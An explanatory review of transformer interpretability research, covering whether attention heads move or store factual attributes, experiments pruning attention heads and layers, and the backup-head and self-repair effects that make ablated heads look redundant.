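# Attention-head redundancy and attribute extraction in transformer language models

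## What would it mean for attention to move facts rather than store them?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. After "Beats Music is owned by", a good model gives "Apple" the highest probability. Researchers divide a fact like this into a subject ("Beats Music"), a relation ("is owned by") and an attribute ("Apple"). The model must encode the link between subject and attribute in its parameters, the numbers set during training, and nearly all of these are in its attention layers and MLP layers. On the division-of-labour view, attention moves information between positions in the text while MLP layers store facts.

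People who think attention moves facts rather than storing them often cite two findings. Researchers can remove many attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, with little loss in performance. And when a model recalls a fact, attention heads usually move the attribute from the subject's position to the position where the model predicts the answer. How far either finding supports the view depends on what "move" and "store" mean, and the everyday meanings of these words overlap too much for an experiment to separate them.

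### The parts of a decoder-only transformer

In a decoder-only transformer, each position can use information from itself and earlier positions, but not later ones. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector starts the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every later layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

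Each block of the model holds an attention layer and an MLP layer. The formulas below follow Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, who leave out bias terms and the normalization step that rescales vectors. If xᵢ is the vector at position i when it enters a block, the block returns

xᵢ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ comes from attention and mᵢ from the MLP layer. The attention term is a sum over heads, and one head contributes

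hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · Wᵥₒ

The sum runs over position i and all positions before it. The attention weight Aᵢⱼ is position j's share of the sum. The head computes these weights anew for every text, and for each i they add up to one. The value-output matrix Wᵥₒ determines what the head writes for a given input. It is the product of two smaller matrices, one that compresses the vector (often to 64 or 128 numbers) and one that expands it again. After training, Wᵥₒ stays the same for every text.

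The MLP layer has no sum over positions:

mᵢ = σ((xᵢ + aᵢ) · W₁) · W₂

W₁ expands the vector, typically to four times its width. The nonlinear function σ then suppresses some of the resulting numbers (a common choice sets every negative number to zero), and W₂ returns the vector to its original width. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives an idealized picture of how such a layer could store a fact. W₁ combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one strongly active number, σ filters out weak accidental activity, and a single large weight in W₂ connects that number to "in San Francisco". Many researchers call MLP layers key-value memories in this sense.

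Only the attention formula contains vectors from other positions. Without attention, the model would have to guess the word after "by" from the word "by" alone. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) state formally in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* that attention transfers differences between positions, while normalization and MLP layers act within a single position. So if a model answers "Apple" for Beats Music and "Google" for YouTube, some attention head must have carried the difference to the last position.

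The architecture therefore ensures that attention moves information, but it does not determine which information moves. A head might read "Apple" from the subject's position because earlier layers had already written it there. It might instead read only "this is Beats Music" and write "Apple" at the destination.

### Moving and storing

An attention head moves an attribute if the vector it reads already contains that attribute. The fact is then stored earlier in the model, in the MLP layer, attention head, or initial token vector that supplied the attribute. A head stores a fact if its own value-output matrix turns the subject's identity into the attribute.

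The difference can be hard to see, even in a model whose vectors have only three coordinates, for name, sport and country. Michael Jordan has name +1, sport +1 (basketball) and country +1 (United States), so the vector at the end of his name is (1, 1, 1). Pelé has name −1, sport −1 (football) and country −1 (Brazil), so his is (−1, −1, −1). The model has to complete a text with the subject's sport, and two heads at the last position each give the subject an attention weight of 1.

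The copying head's value-output matrix is all zeros except for a 1 that maps sport to sport. The lookup head's matrix also has a single 1, but it maps name to sport. For Jordan, both heads write (0, 1, 0), which means basketball. By the definitions above, the copying head moves the attribute and the lookup head stores the fact.

| Vector at the subject | Copying head writes | Lookup head writes |
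|---|---|---|
| Jordan: (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Pelé: (−1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Jordan with Pelé's sport: (1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Jordan with Pelé's name: (−1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |

If a model contains only one of these heads and an experimenter deletes its output, the last position loses (0, 1, 0) whichever head it was, so the damage is identical. Replacing Jordan's whole vector with Pelé's does not distinguish them either, since both heads then switch to football. The experimenter can tell the heads apart only by changing the sport and leaving the name alone (or the reverse), or by looking at where the 1 is in the value-output matrix. If the model contains both heads, the last position receives (0, 2, 0), and deleting either one still leaves basketball as the answer. The lack of damage then does not show which head moved the fact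 and which stored it.

Real models complicate this picture because their vectors have no labelled coordinates. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, properties seem to correspond to directions in the vector space, and a model can have more of these directions than dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. This makes it hard to change a person's sport without also affecting the name. A vector can also contain an attribute only faintly, among hundreds of others, and a single head can do some moving and some storing.

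A head that moves an attribute may also have to convert it, because the direction that represents "basketball" at the subject's position may differ from the direction that raises the score of the token "basketball" at the final position. This still counts as moving under the definitions, because the attribute was already present at the subject's position. One practical sign of moving is that the same conversion works for every basketball player, whereas a head that stores facts needs weights that distinguish one player from another.

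Trained models provide examples of both moving and storing. Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers. In a one-layer model, they judged 10 of the 12 heads to be significantly engaged in copying, which they define roughly as mapping a vector to itself. They tested for copying using the eigenvalues of the matrix that links the token a head reads to the tokens it promotes. Copying requires positive eigenvalues, but they considered these strong evidence rather than proof, and they could not settle on one exact definition of a copying matrix. The same family of models also learned that when "Israel" appears earlier and the current token is "K", the next token may well be "nes", as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. Without MLP layers, that association could be stored only in the attention weights and the matrices that turn tokens into vectors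 and back.

### Three methods for looking inside

Ablation means removing a component's output during a run and measuring what gets worse. The experimenter must replace that output, commonly with zeros, the component's average output, or its output on some other text. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models react to ablation, describes zeros as the simplest choice but says they typically put the network in a state unlike any that occurred in training. It describes outputs from other real texts as probably the most principled choice.

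Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the output of one MLP layer, inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". Patching from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and patching in the opposite direction tests whether the component is necessary to keep it.

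Patching can find only the components that process what differs between the two prompts, so the result depends on the choice of prompts. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which examines how a model assembles a word from its tokens, used 6,254 pairs of words that shared their first token. In each pair, the model assembled one word properly but not the other. Patching the first layer's attention output at the second token closed 1% of the gap between them, and patching the MLP output closed 53%. Attention still brought in the first token, but that token was the same in both words, so patching attention changed almost nothing.

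Vocabulary projection, or the "logit lens", takes a vector from the middle of the model and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as if it came from the last layer, which gives a ranked list of tokens. When Geva and colleagues did this for "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They warn that the list only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers.

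Of the three methods, projection comes closest to the definitions of moving and storing. Applied to the vector that a head reads, it shows roughly whether the attribute was already there. Geva and colleagues also apply it to the value-output matrix, which produces a table that maps tokens to tokens. Looking up a subject in this table shows whether the matrix maps it to the attribute. This check is also approximate, because the table starts from raw token vectors, while the head in a running model reads vectors that many layers have already altered.

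### Two views of where facts sit

The description of attention as moving information comes largely from Elhage and colleagues, who call this the fundamental action of attention heads. They argue that a head's computation has two separable parts. The attention weights select the positions the head reads from, and the value-output matrix determines what it reads there and how it writes the result. This describes the form of the computation, so it applies to the lookup head as much as to the copying head, and their own Knesset example would satisfy it. It also does not imply that MLP layers store facts, since their detailed analysis covered models without MLP layers, an omission they call a major weakness of the work.

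Beckmann and Queloz later described attention heads as routers and MLP layers as the main place where a model recalls associated information. They concede in a footnote that a head also transforms what it carries, and so can be seen as recalling information too. They treat MLP layers as the primary site because these layers hold more than two thirds of a model's parameters. This shows that MLP layers have the most room for facts, but not that the facts are stored there. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) builds the division into a design in which attention delivers a noisy key, the MLP layer returns the matching fact, and swapping the MLP layer edits the facts.

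*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) gives the most explicit recent statement of this idea, along with an experiment. The researchers trained small transformers with a single attention layer to memorize random strings of 100 bits, then trained them on new strings until they had forgotten the old ones. They then combined the final attention weights with MLP weights saved just before the switch. This hybrid recalled the old strings at better than chance, although its attention weights came from a model that had forgotten them, so the saved MLP weights must have held something specific to those strings. The result falls well short of showing that the attention weights held nothing. Random bit strings also have no subject or relation, so the experiment is only weak evidence about how models store facts such as those about Beats Music.

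The rival view is that both attention and MLP layers store facts. Geva and colleagues describe attention heads as extracting attributes, but they also report that these heads often encode subject-attribute mappings in their own parameters. Dong, Noci and colleagues froze parts of a transformer during training in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025), and concluded that MLP layers are responsible for memorization but "collaborate" with attention on it. The balance may also vary by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) places facts mainly in early MLP layers for GPT and LLaMA models, and to a substantial extent in early attention layers for Qwen models. The task itself doesn't require a division of labour, since *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs two networks for the same recall problem, one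 with an MLP layer and one with only attention heads.

The two views predict different results if we erase the attribute from the vector at the subject's position but keep the subject's identity. If heads only move attributes, the erasure should remove their contribution to the answer, and their value-output matrices should contain general rules with no entries for particular people or companies. If facts are spread over both attention and MLP layers, some heads should still write "Apple" when they can read only "Beats Music".

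## How many attention heads can be removed without harm?

Two papers are the usual evidence that a trained transformer can still work well after losing many of its attention heads. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed about 20% of the heads in a translation model before its translations became noticeably worse. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 79% of the heads in one part of a similar model. The two groups removed heads in different ways, so the percentages don't contradict each other.

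Both groups used encoder-decoder transformers, which have three kinds of attention layer. The encoder reads the source sentence, and its self-attention heads can read from any position in it. The decoder writes the translation one token at a time. Its self-attention heads read from the translation so far, and its encoder-decoder heads read from the encoder's output. Only the encoder-decoder heads can bring information from the source sentence into the translation. Both groups scored translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's short word sequences match those in a human translation.

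### Removing one head at a time

Michel and colleagues took a trained English-to-French model with six layers of each kind and 16 heads per layer, so 288 heads in all. They also tested BERT, an encoder-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave each head h a mask variable ξₕ that multiplies its output:

attention output = Σₕ ξₕ · Attₕ(x)

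This is an ordinary attention layer when every ξₕ is 1. Setting one ξₕ to 0 replaces that head's output with zeros and leaves all the weights unchanged. If the score stays about the same, Michel and colleagues call the head redundant "given the rest of the model".

The full translation model scored 36.05 BLEU. Removing a single head changed the score significantly (p < 0.01) for only 8 of the 96 encoder self-attention heads, and in 4 of those 8 cases the score rose. The most harmful removal lowered it by 0.53 BLEU. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 96 tests at this threshold, so one or two of the eight may be noise. The other 88 heads may also have had effects too small to detect, since Michel and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets were rather small. They repeated the ablations on text from a different domain, and the correlation between a head's effects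 on the two test sets was above 0.5 for both models.

They then cut one layer at a time down to a single head, leaving the rest of the model whole. For each layer, they tried keeping each head in turn and reported the best result. BERT's accuracy did not drop significantly for any layer, and the largest drop was 0.96 percentage points. The translation model also lost little for most layers. The exception was the last encoder-decoder layer, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU, more than a third of the full score.

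Using the test data to choose which single head to keep in a layer makes the results look better than they should. Michel and colleagues also chose the head on one dataset and tested the model on another. Cutting a layer to one head then significantly lowered the translation model's score for half of its 18 attention layers, with a loss of 18.89 BLEU for the last encoder-decoder layer. BERT still showed no significant loss for any layer.

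The layer where removing heads does harm is one of those that pass information from the source sentence to the translation. This fits the idea that attention matters most for moving information, though translation scores don't show where a model stores facts.

### Removing heads together

Heads that are redundant one at a time may not be redundant together: a model with both the copying head and the lookup head can lose either one, but not both. There are far too many combinations of 288 heads to test them all, so Michel and colleagues ranked the heads with an importance score:

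Iₕ = average over texts x of |∂L(x)/∂ξₕ|

L(x) is the loss, the model's error on text x. The derivative measures how fast the loss changes as the mask moves away from 1, which roughly estimates how much removing the head would change the loss. By the chain rule, the derivative equals the dot product of the head's output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. One forward and one backward pass per text therefore give the scores for every head.

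The absolute value prevents effects in opposite directions from cancelling out. If the derivative is +0.2 on half of the texts and −0.2 on the other half, the plain average is zero even though the head matters on every text. Averaging the absolute values gives the head a score of 0.2. Michel and colleagues also rescaled the scores within each layer.

They removed heads in order of Iₕ, lowest first, 10% of all heads at a time, without retraining. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40%, roughly 58 heads in each case, before performance fell sharply. Ranking heads by Iₕ worked better than ranking them by their individual ablation results.

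The share of heads that could be removed also depended on the task and the type of attention. Among BERT models fine-tuned for other tasks, the one for sentiment classification could lose up to 60% of its heads, and those for judging grammaticality or recognizing paraphrases could lose up to 50%. In the translation model, removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads was catastrophic, but either kind of self-attention could lose 80% of its heads and the model would still reach a BLEU score of around 30.

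Michel and colleagues also pruned a smaller German-to-English model at each stage of its training. During the first two passes through the data, the score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass onwards, the model kept 85 to 90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed. The differences in importance between heads therefore developed during training.

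Later summaries sometimes overstate these results. For example, Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, say Michel and colleagues found that one head per layer is often sufficient. That is true of many layers when only one layer is reduced at a time, but Michel and colleagues conclude that neither model can be reduced to one head in every layer without retraining or a substantial loss of performance.

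### Pruning while training continues

Voita and colleagues trained smaller models to translate from English into Russian, German and French, each with 48 encoder heads (six layers of eight). Before pruning, they traced each model's predictions back through the network to estimate how much each head contributed. In each layer, a few heads contributed far more than the rest, and many of these had a recognizable role.

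Positional heads put their largest attention weight on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads found words in a particular grammatical relation clearly more often than a guess based on the most common distance between such words. In one English-to-Russian model, for example, the best head for linking verbs to their objects was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the guess. Each model also had a head in its first layer that tended to attend to rare words. In the model trained on film subtitles, this head put its largest weight on the rarest token in 66% of sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon token.

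To test whether the other heads were needed, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate gᵢ. A gate works like Michel and colleagues' mask variable, except that the model learns its value during training. Ideally, training would penalize the number of nonzero gates, known as the L0 norm, but this count changes in whole-number steps and so has no useful gradient.

They therefore made each gate random during training. A gate could take any value from 0 to 1, with some probability of being exactly 0 and some of being exactly 1. The relaxed penalty adds up the probabilities that the gates are not zero:

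L_C = Σᵢ P(gᵢ ≠ 0)

This is the expected number of open gates. Three heads with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give a penalty of 1.5. Since the probabilities change smoothly, ordinary training can reduce the penalty along with the translation loss:

total loss = translation loss + λ · L_C

A larger λ closes more gates. By the end of training, almost every gate was either nearly certain to be open or nearly certain to be closed, so the researchers could delete the heads whose gates were closed.

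Starting from a fully trained model, the encoder and its gates were trained further. The decoder's weights stayed fixed so that the decoder could not take over the functions of the missing encoder heads. The English-to-Russian model scored within 0.15 BLEU of the full model after losing 38 of its 48 encoder heads. On film subtitles, removing 44 of the 48 heads lowered the score by 0.25 BLEU.

When 17 heads remained, each role described above still had at least one head performing it, including attention to rare words. Voita and colleagues report that the positional and syntactic heads were removed last. As the number of heads fell, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well.

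They also tried gates on all 144 heads in the encoder and decoder. The model kept its full score of 29.6 BLEU with 75 heads and reached 28.90 with only 26. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads reached 28.41. Having more heads during training seems to help a model even if it can do without most of them afterwards.

### Why the percentages differ

The main reason for the gap is probably retraining. When Michel and colleagues left their translation model with 20% of its encoder self-attention heads, it scored around 30 BLEU, about 6 points below the full model. Voita and colleagues' model kept a similar share, 21%, and lost 0.15 points. This comparison is rough because the models and data were different. But Voita and colleagues' encoder could adapt as it lost heads, and the movement of roles between heads shows that it did.

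The percentages also refer to different sets of heads. Michel and colleagues' 20% is a share of all the heads in the model, while Voita and colleagues' 79% is a share of only the encoder self-attention heads, which they found easiest to prune. When Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads, they could remove 48% with no loss and 60% with a loss of 0.24 BLEU.

Pruning heads without retraining shows that the existing model did not need them to reach a given score. When the model is retrained after pruning, reaching that score shows only that it can learn to compensate for the missing heads, which may have been useful before they were removed.

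Livertovsky and colleagues provide more recent evidence on retraining. To make the remaining heads complement each other, they group heads with similar attention patterns and keep only the head with the highest gradient importance in each group, using essentially Michel and colleagues' score. They then retrain the pruned model for three passes through the data. On the same sentence-inference task that Michel and colleagues used, BERT-base lost 1.2 points of accuracy when it kept 47% of its heads and 2.4 points when it kept 19%.

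They also compared methods on BERT-large, which has 384 heads, keeping about 15% of the heads each time. The full model scored 86.5%. Their method scored 84.0%, and another method that trained the weights and the head selection together scored 84.5%. Two methods that didn't retrain the model after pruning scored 57.8% and 48.8%. Retraining may not account for the whole difference, because each method also made its own selection of which heads to keep.

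Quite different sets of heads can support similar performance after retraining. In a comparison on sentiment classification, Livertovsky and colleagues' method and the jointly trained rival each reduced BERT-base to 26 heads, but only 11 heads were in both sets. Across repeated runs at this level of pruning, the methods averaged 51.0% and 48.4% accuracy, against 53.6% for the full model. Which heads count as redundant depends on the pruning method and the task as well as the model. Livertovsky and colleagues tested only BERT encoders and left models that generate text to future work.

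### Heads that attend to the first token

For large decoder-only models, the closest recent equivalent to the 2019 experiments comes from Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. They studied heads that give most of their attention weight to the first token, a marker that opens every text and has no meaning of its own. For a text of T tokens, they measured this with a sink score:

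sink score = (1/T) · Σᵢ Aᵢ₁

Aᵢ₁ is the weight that position i gives to the first position. A score of 0.8 means that on average 80% of the head's attention goes to the opening marker.

A head's attention weights must add up to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Sok and colleagues think heads place the surplus attention on the marker. The marker comes first, and the first position in a decoder can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same for every text. A head that attends almost entirely to the marker therefore outputs almost the same vector each time, which gives later layers little information about the text.

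Sok and colleagues removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, which have 272, 1,024 and 1,152 heads, and tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Removing heads with high sink scores had almost no effect, while removing heads with low scores sometimes reduced accuracy, most clearly in Gemma, which has the fewest heads. The high-scoring heads were mostly in the later layers. Llama also had some in its early layers, and removing heads from those layers occasionally reduced accuracy.

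They then removed the highest-scoring heads together, sparing the first and last blocks, without retraining. At a pruning ratio of 12.5% (they do not specify whether this counts heads or parameters), average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only slightly, from 0.648 to 0.641 for Gemma-3-4B, from 0.673 to 0.669 for Llama and from 0.649 to 0.643 for Qwen. Ranking components by the size of their weights instead lowered Gemma-3-4B's accuracy to 0.543 at the same ratio, so the choice of what to remove mattered a great deal.

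At the same 12.5% ratio, removing heads lowered scores on tests that required the models to write out an answer, though the multiple-choice averages alone would have suggested that these heads were redundant. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.861 to 0.317, and its score on a programming test fell from 0.750 to 0.543. On TriviaQA, whose questions are closer to the Beats Music example, Llama's accuracy fell from 0.704 to 0.634 and Qwen's from 0.442 to 0.376.

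Sok and colleagues computed the sink scores on MMLU questions. Heads that are idle on those questions may be active during a calculation, or small errors may build up over a long written answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Sok and colleagues also list models of 70 billion parameters and above as untested.

### Dropping whole attention layers

Other researchers have removed entire attention layers from decoder models, including much larger ones. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, scored each attention layer by how much it changes the direction of the residual stream:

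S = 1 − cosine similarity(x, x + a)

Here x is the vector that enters the attention layer and a is the layer's output. If x + a points in almost the same direction as x, the cosine similarity is close to 1 and S is close to 0. He and colleagues computed S once on sample texts, removed the attention layers with the lowest values in a single step, and did not retrain. They kept the MLP layers in the same blocks.

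The table gives the results of removing half of the attention layers. The average covers eight benchmarks for Llama-2 and four for Llama-3, all multiple-choice or yes/no.

| Model | Attention layers removed | Average before and after | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 20 of 40 | 68.2 → 64.9 | 55.1 → 51.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 40 of 80 | 73.9 → 71.5 | 68.5 → 66.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 67.6 → 55.4 | 65.5 → 38.2 |
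| Llama-3-70B | 40 of 80 | 75.1 → 73.3 | 78.7 → 77.1 |

The abstract by He and colleagues gives the loss for Llama-2-70B as 2.4%, which is the difference in percentage points. Relative to the original average, the loss is 3.2%. The larger models tolerated losing layers better. Llama-3-8B lost very little on MMLU when 8 layers were removed, but when more were removed it lost most of its advantage over random guessing, which scores about 25%.

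*Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) reports a similar result for Llama-2-13B, which lost 1.8% of its average score when a third of its attention layers were removed. The workshop version of the paper gives 0.9% for the same removal, so the figure is somewhat uncertain. Both versions report that the deeper attention layers are the ones to drop. In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025), the selection methods also mostly picked attention layers in the second half of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

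Even the later layers' apparent spare capacity is limited. Sok and colleagues removed 23 of the 34 attention layers from Gemma-3-4B, and its average accuracy fell from 0.648 to 0.331, close to chance. Removing four whole blocks, which have about as many parameters as those 23 attention layers, reduced it to 0.589.

Removing MLP layers did much more harm than removing attention layers in He and colleagues' experiments. Llama-2-70B scored an average of 73.8 without 32 of its attention layers, but only 55.7 without 32 of its MLP layers. *ShortGPT* (2024) found the same contrast in the last layer of Llama-2-7B. Removing that layer's attention raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.60 to 7.65, whereas removing its MLP raised it to 12.35.

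The idea that MLP layers store facts doesn't explain this contrast well when the tests are considered individually. When He and colleagues removed 16 MLP layers from Llama-2-70B, its score on MMLU, which requires a lot of factual knowledge, went from 68.5 to 69.1, while its score on a yes/no reading test fell from 83.8 to 53.6. The removed layers evidently mattered for something other than the knowledge that MMLU tests. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an expanded study, reports that dropping MLP layers severely impairs the model's ability to distinguish between tokens, which would damage performance on almost any task.

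The 2026 study also found redundancy in the attention layers of randomly initialized models. It attributes the redundancy partly to the small size of attention outputs relative to the residual stream. If so, S partly reflects the architecture rather than how a trained model divides its work. Even a small update can matter a great deal if it contains the one piece of information that the last position lacks.

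*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* describes a more direct experiment on knowledge storage. The researchers removed whole layers, attention and MLP together, then briefly fine-tuned the models to repair the damage. Some models lost up to half of their layers with minimal loss on question-answering tests. The researchers reason that weights can't be necessary for storing the knowledge behind an answer if the model still answers correctly without them. By that standard, neither the attention layers nor the MLP layers they removed were necessary for these questions.

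Removing attention again harms performance on mathematics more than on other tasks. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) skipped attention in the top layers of several models and kept the MLP layers. Some models were surprisingly robust on questions about capital cities, reading comprehension and news articles, but every model fell to chance on mathematical exercises. The paper suggests that every token of an exercise matters to the answer, so the model may need attention in the top layers too.

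In models that turn a text into a single vector for search, the ranking of attention and MLP layers can reverse, so that attention layers are harder to remove. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) examined E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral-7B tuned for search. It represents a document by the vector at its last token. When the researchers removed some of its attention layers, the model could no longer separate relevant from irrelevant documents, but it largely kept this ability when they removed MLP layers instead. They suspect that attention is critical in this model because it has to gather the document's content into one position. Models that average the vectors from all positions coped better with losing attention layers.

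## Does a removable head do nothing?

Researchers can delete many heads from a trained model without lowering its score, but this doesn't show that those heads held nothing the model needed, or that attention doesn't store facts. In trained models, other components sometimes compensate for a missing head, and sometimes the test hardly ever depends on what the head does. The same argument would also rule out fact storage in MLP layers, because Llama-2-70B kept its MMLU score after losing 16 of them.

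### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave the first clear example of such compensation. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". They measured its performance by the logit difference, the score it gives "Mary" minus the score it gives "John", which averaged 3.56.

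Three heads in the later layers account for much of the prediction at the last position. They attend strongly to "Mary" and copy the name, so Wang and colleagues call them name mover heads. To test the copying, the researchers passed names through these heads' value-output matrices. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

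The researchers then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average output on sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This kept the grammatical information but removed the names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now wrote "Mary" at the last position. The researchers picked out the eight heads with the most influence after the ablation and called them backup name mover heads. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two favoured "John".

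Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the measurement with their own prompts. When they removed the name movers, the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise preserved the answer, they removed the name movers and held the backup heads' outputs at their values in the intact model. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

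Ablating one head at a time can therefore miss both groups, as it would miss the copying head and the lookup head in a model with both. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single heads in an intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. In GPT-2 small, they ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they ranked heads by how much this effect grew after they removed the name movers, the figure rose to 94%.

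### The Hydra effect during factual recall

*The Hydra Effect* reports similar compensation when a model recalls facts. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball. They replaced one whole attention layer's output at the last position with its output on other prompts from the same set.

The researchers compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top answer, with every other component held constant. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and the outputs of later layers are allowed to change as a result. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although the researchers had expected it to be at least as large because an ablation might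 also disrupt later layers.

Part of the reason was that a later attention layer increased its own contribution, which is called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers also contributed to the recovery. They often lowered the top answer's score in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. For attention layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. If such a layer contributed 2 points directly, ablating it would lower the score by only about 0.6.

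A factual answer can thus survive the removal of an attention layer that normally contributes a lot to it. This doesn't show whether the later attention layer moved the attribute or stored it.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2 small.

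### Self-repair on ordinary text

Names and facts are narrow tests, and the Hydra experiments removed whole layers rather than heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of its training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

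Here Δlogit is the change in the score of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on that score. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, and removing it lowers the score by 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model makes up for 60% of the loss.

They found self-repair for many heads, especially those in later layers, and also in several other models of different sizes and families. On average it was incomplete, so removing a head usually still did some damage. It also varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct token's score rose after the ablation.

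Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may help explain why Michel and colleagues could remove individual heads without much loss. They also argue that ablation is still useful for finding the most important heads, because repair is incomplete and these heads matter so much more than the others. Ablation is less reliable for moderately important heads, which repair could make look redundant.

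### Where the compensation comes from

Some self-repair needs no response from any later head or MLP layer. Before a model calculates its final scores, it divides the last vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and every remaining contribution to the score grows. Rushing and Nanda write the effect of removing a head from the last layer as

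Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

For example, if the correct token's score is 15, the head's direct contribution is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

They estimate that in many layers this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call the figure a rough guide. The type of ablation also matters. They tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Setting its output to zero reduced the divisor on every token, while replacing it with the head's output from other text reduced the divisor on about 91% of them. Michel and colleagues set heads to zero, so rescaling could account for some of the redundancy they measured.

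A second cause is that a later component may have been cancelling part of the head's effect. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a token's score and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often did much of the compensating in this way. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

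Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and in each model they identified one or two MLP neurons responsible for about half of the answer's strength. They then changed these neurons' signal in steps, rather than deleting the neurons, and measured how 81 later parts of the models responded. A true backup should not respond until the signal is nearly gone. But 68 of the 81 parts responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those 68 moved in the opposite direction to the signal, which suggests that these 52 were already opposing it in the intact model.

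They repeated the test on GPT-2 small with the Mary-and-John sentences. Of the ten heads that the change could affect, seven followed a straight line, all in the opposing direction. This conflicts with the description of backup heads as dormant. Gong and colleagues also measured 0.57 for the eight heads before any ablation, so those heads were not inactive as a group. But the other three of the ten heads did not fit the line, and the main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task. On either account, the damage from deleting a head isn't the same as the head's contribution in the intact model.

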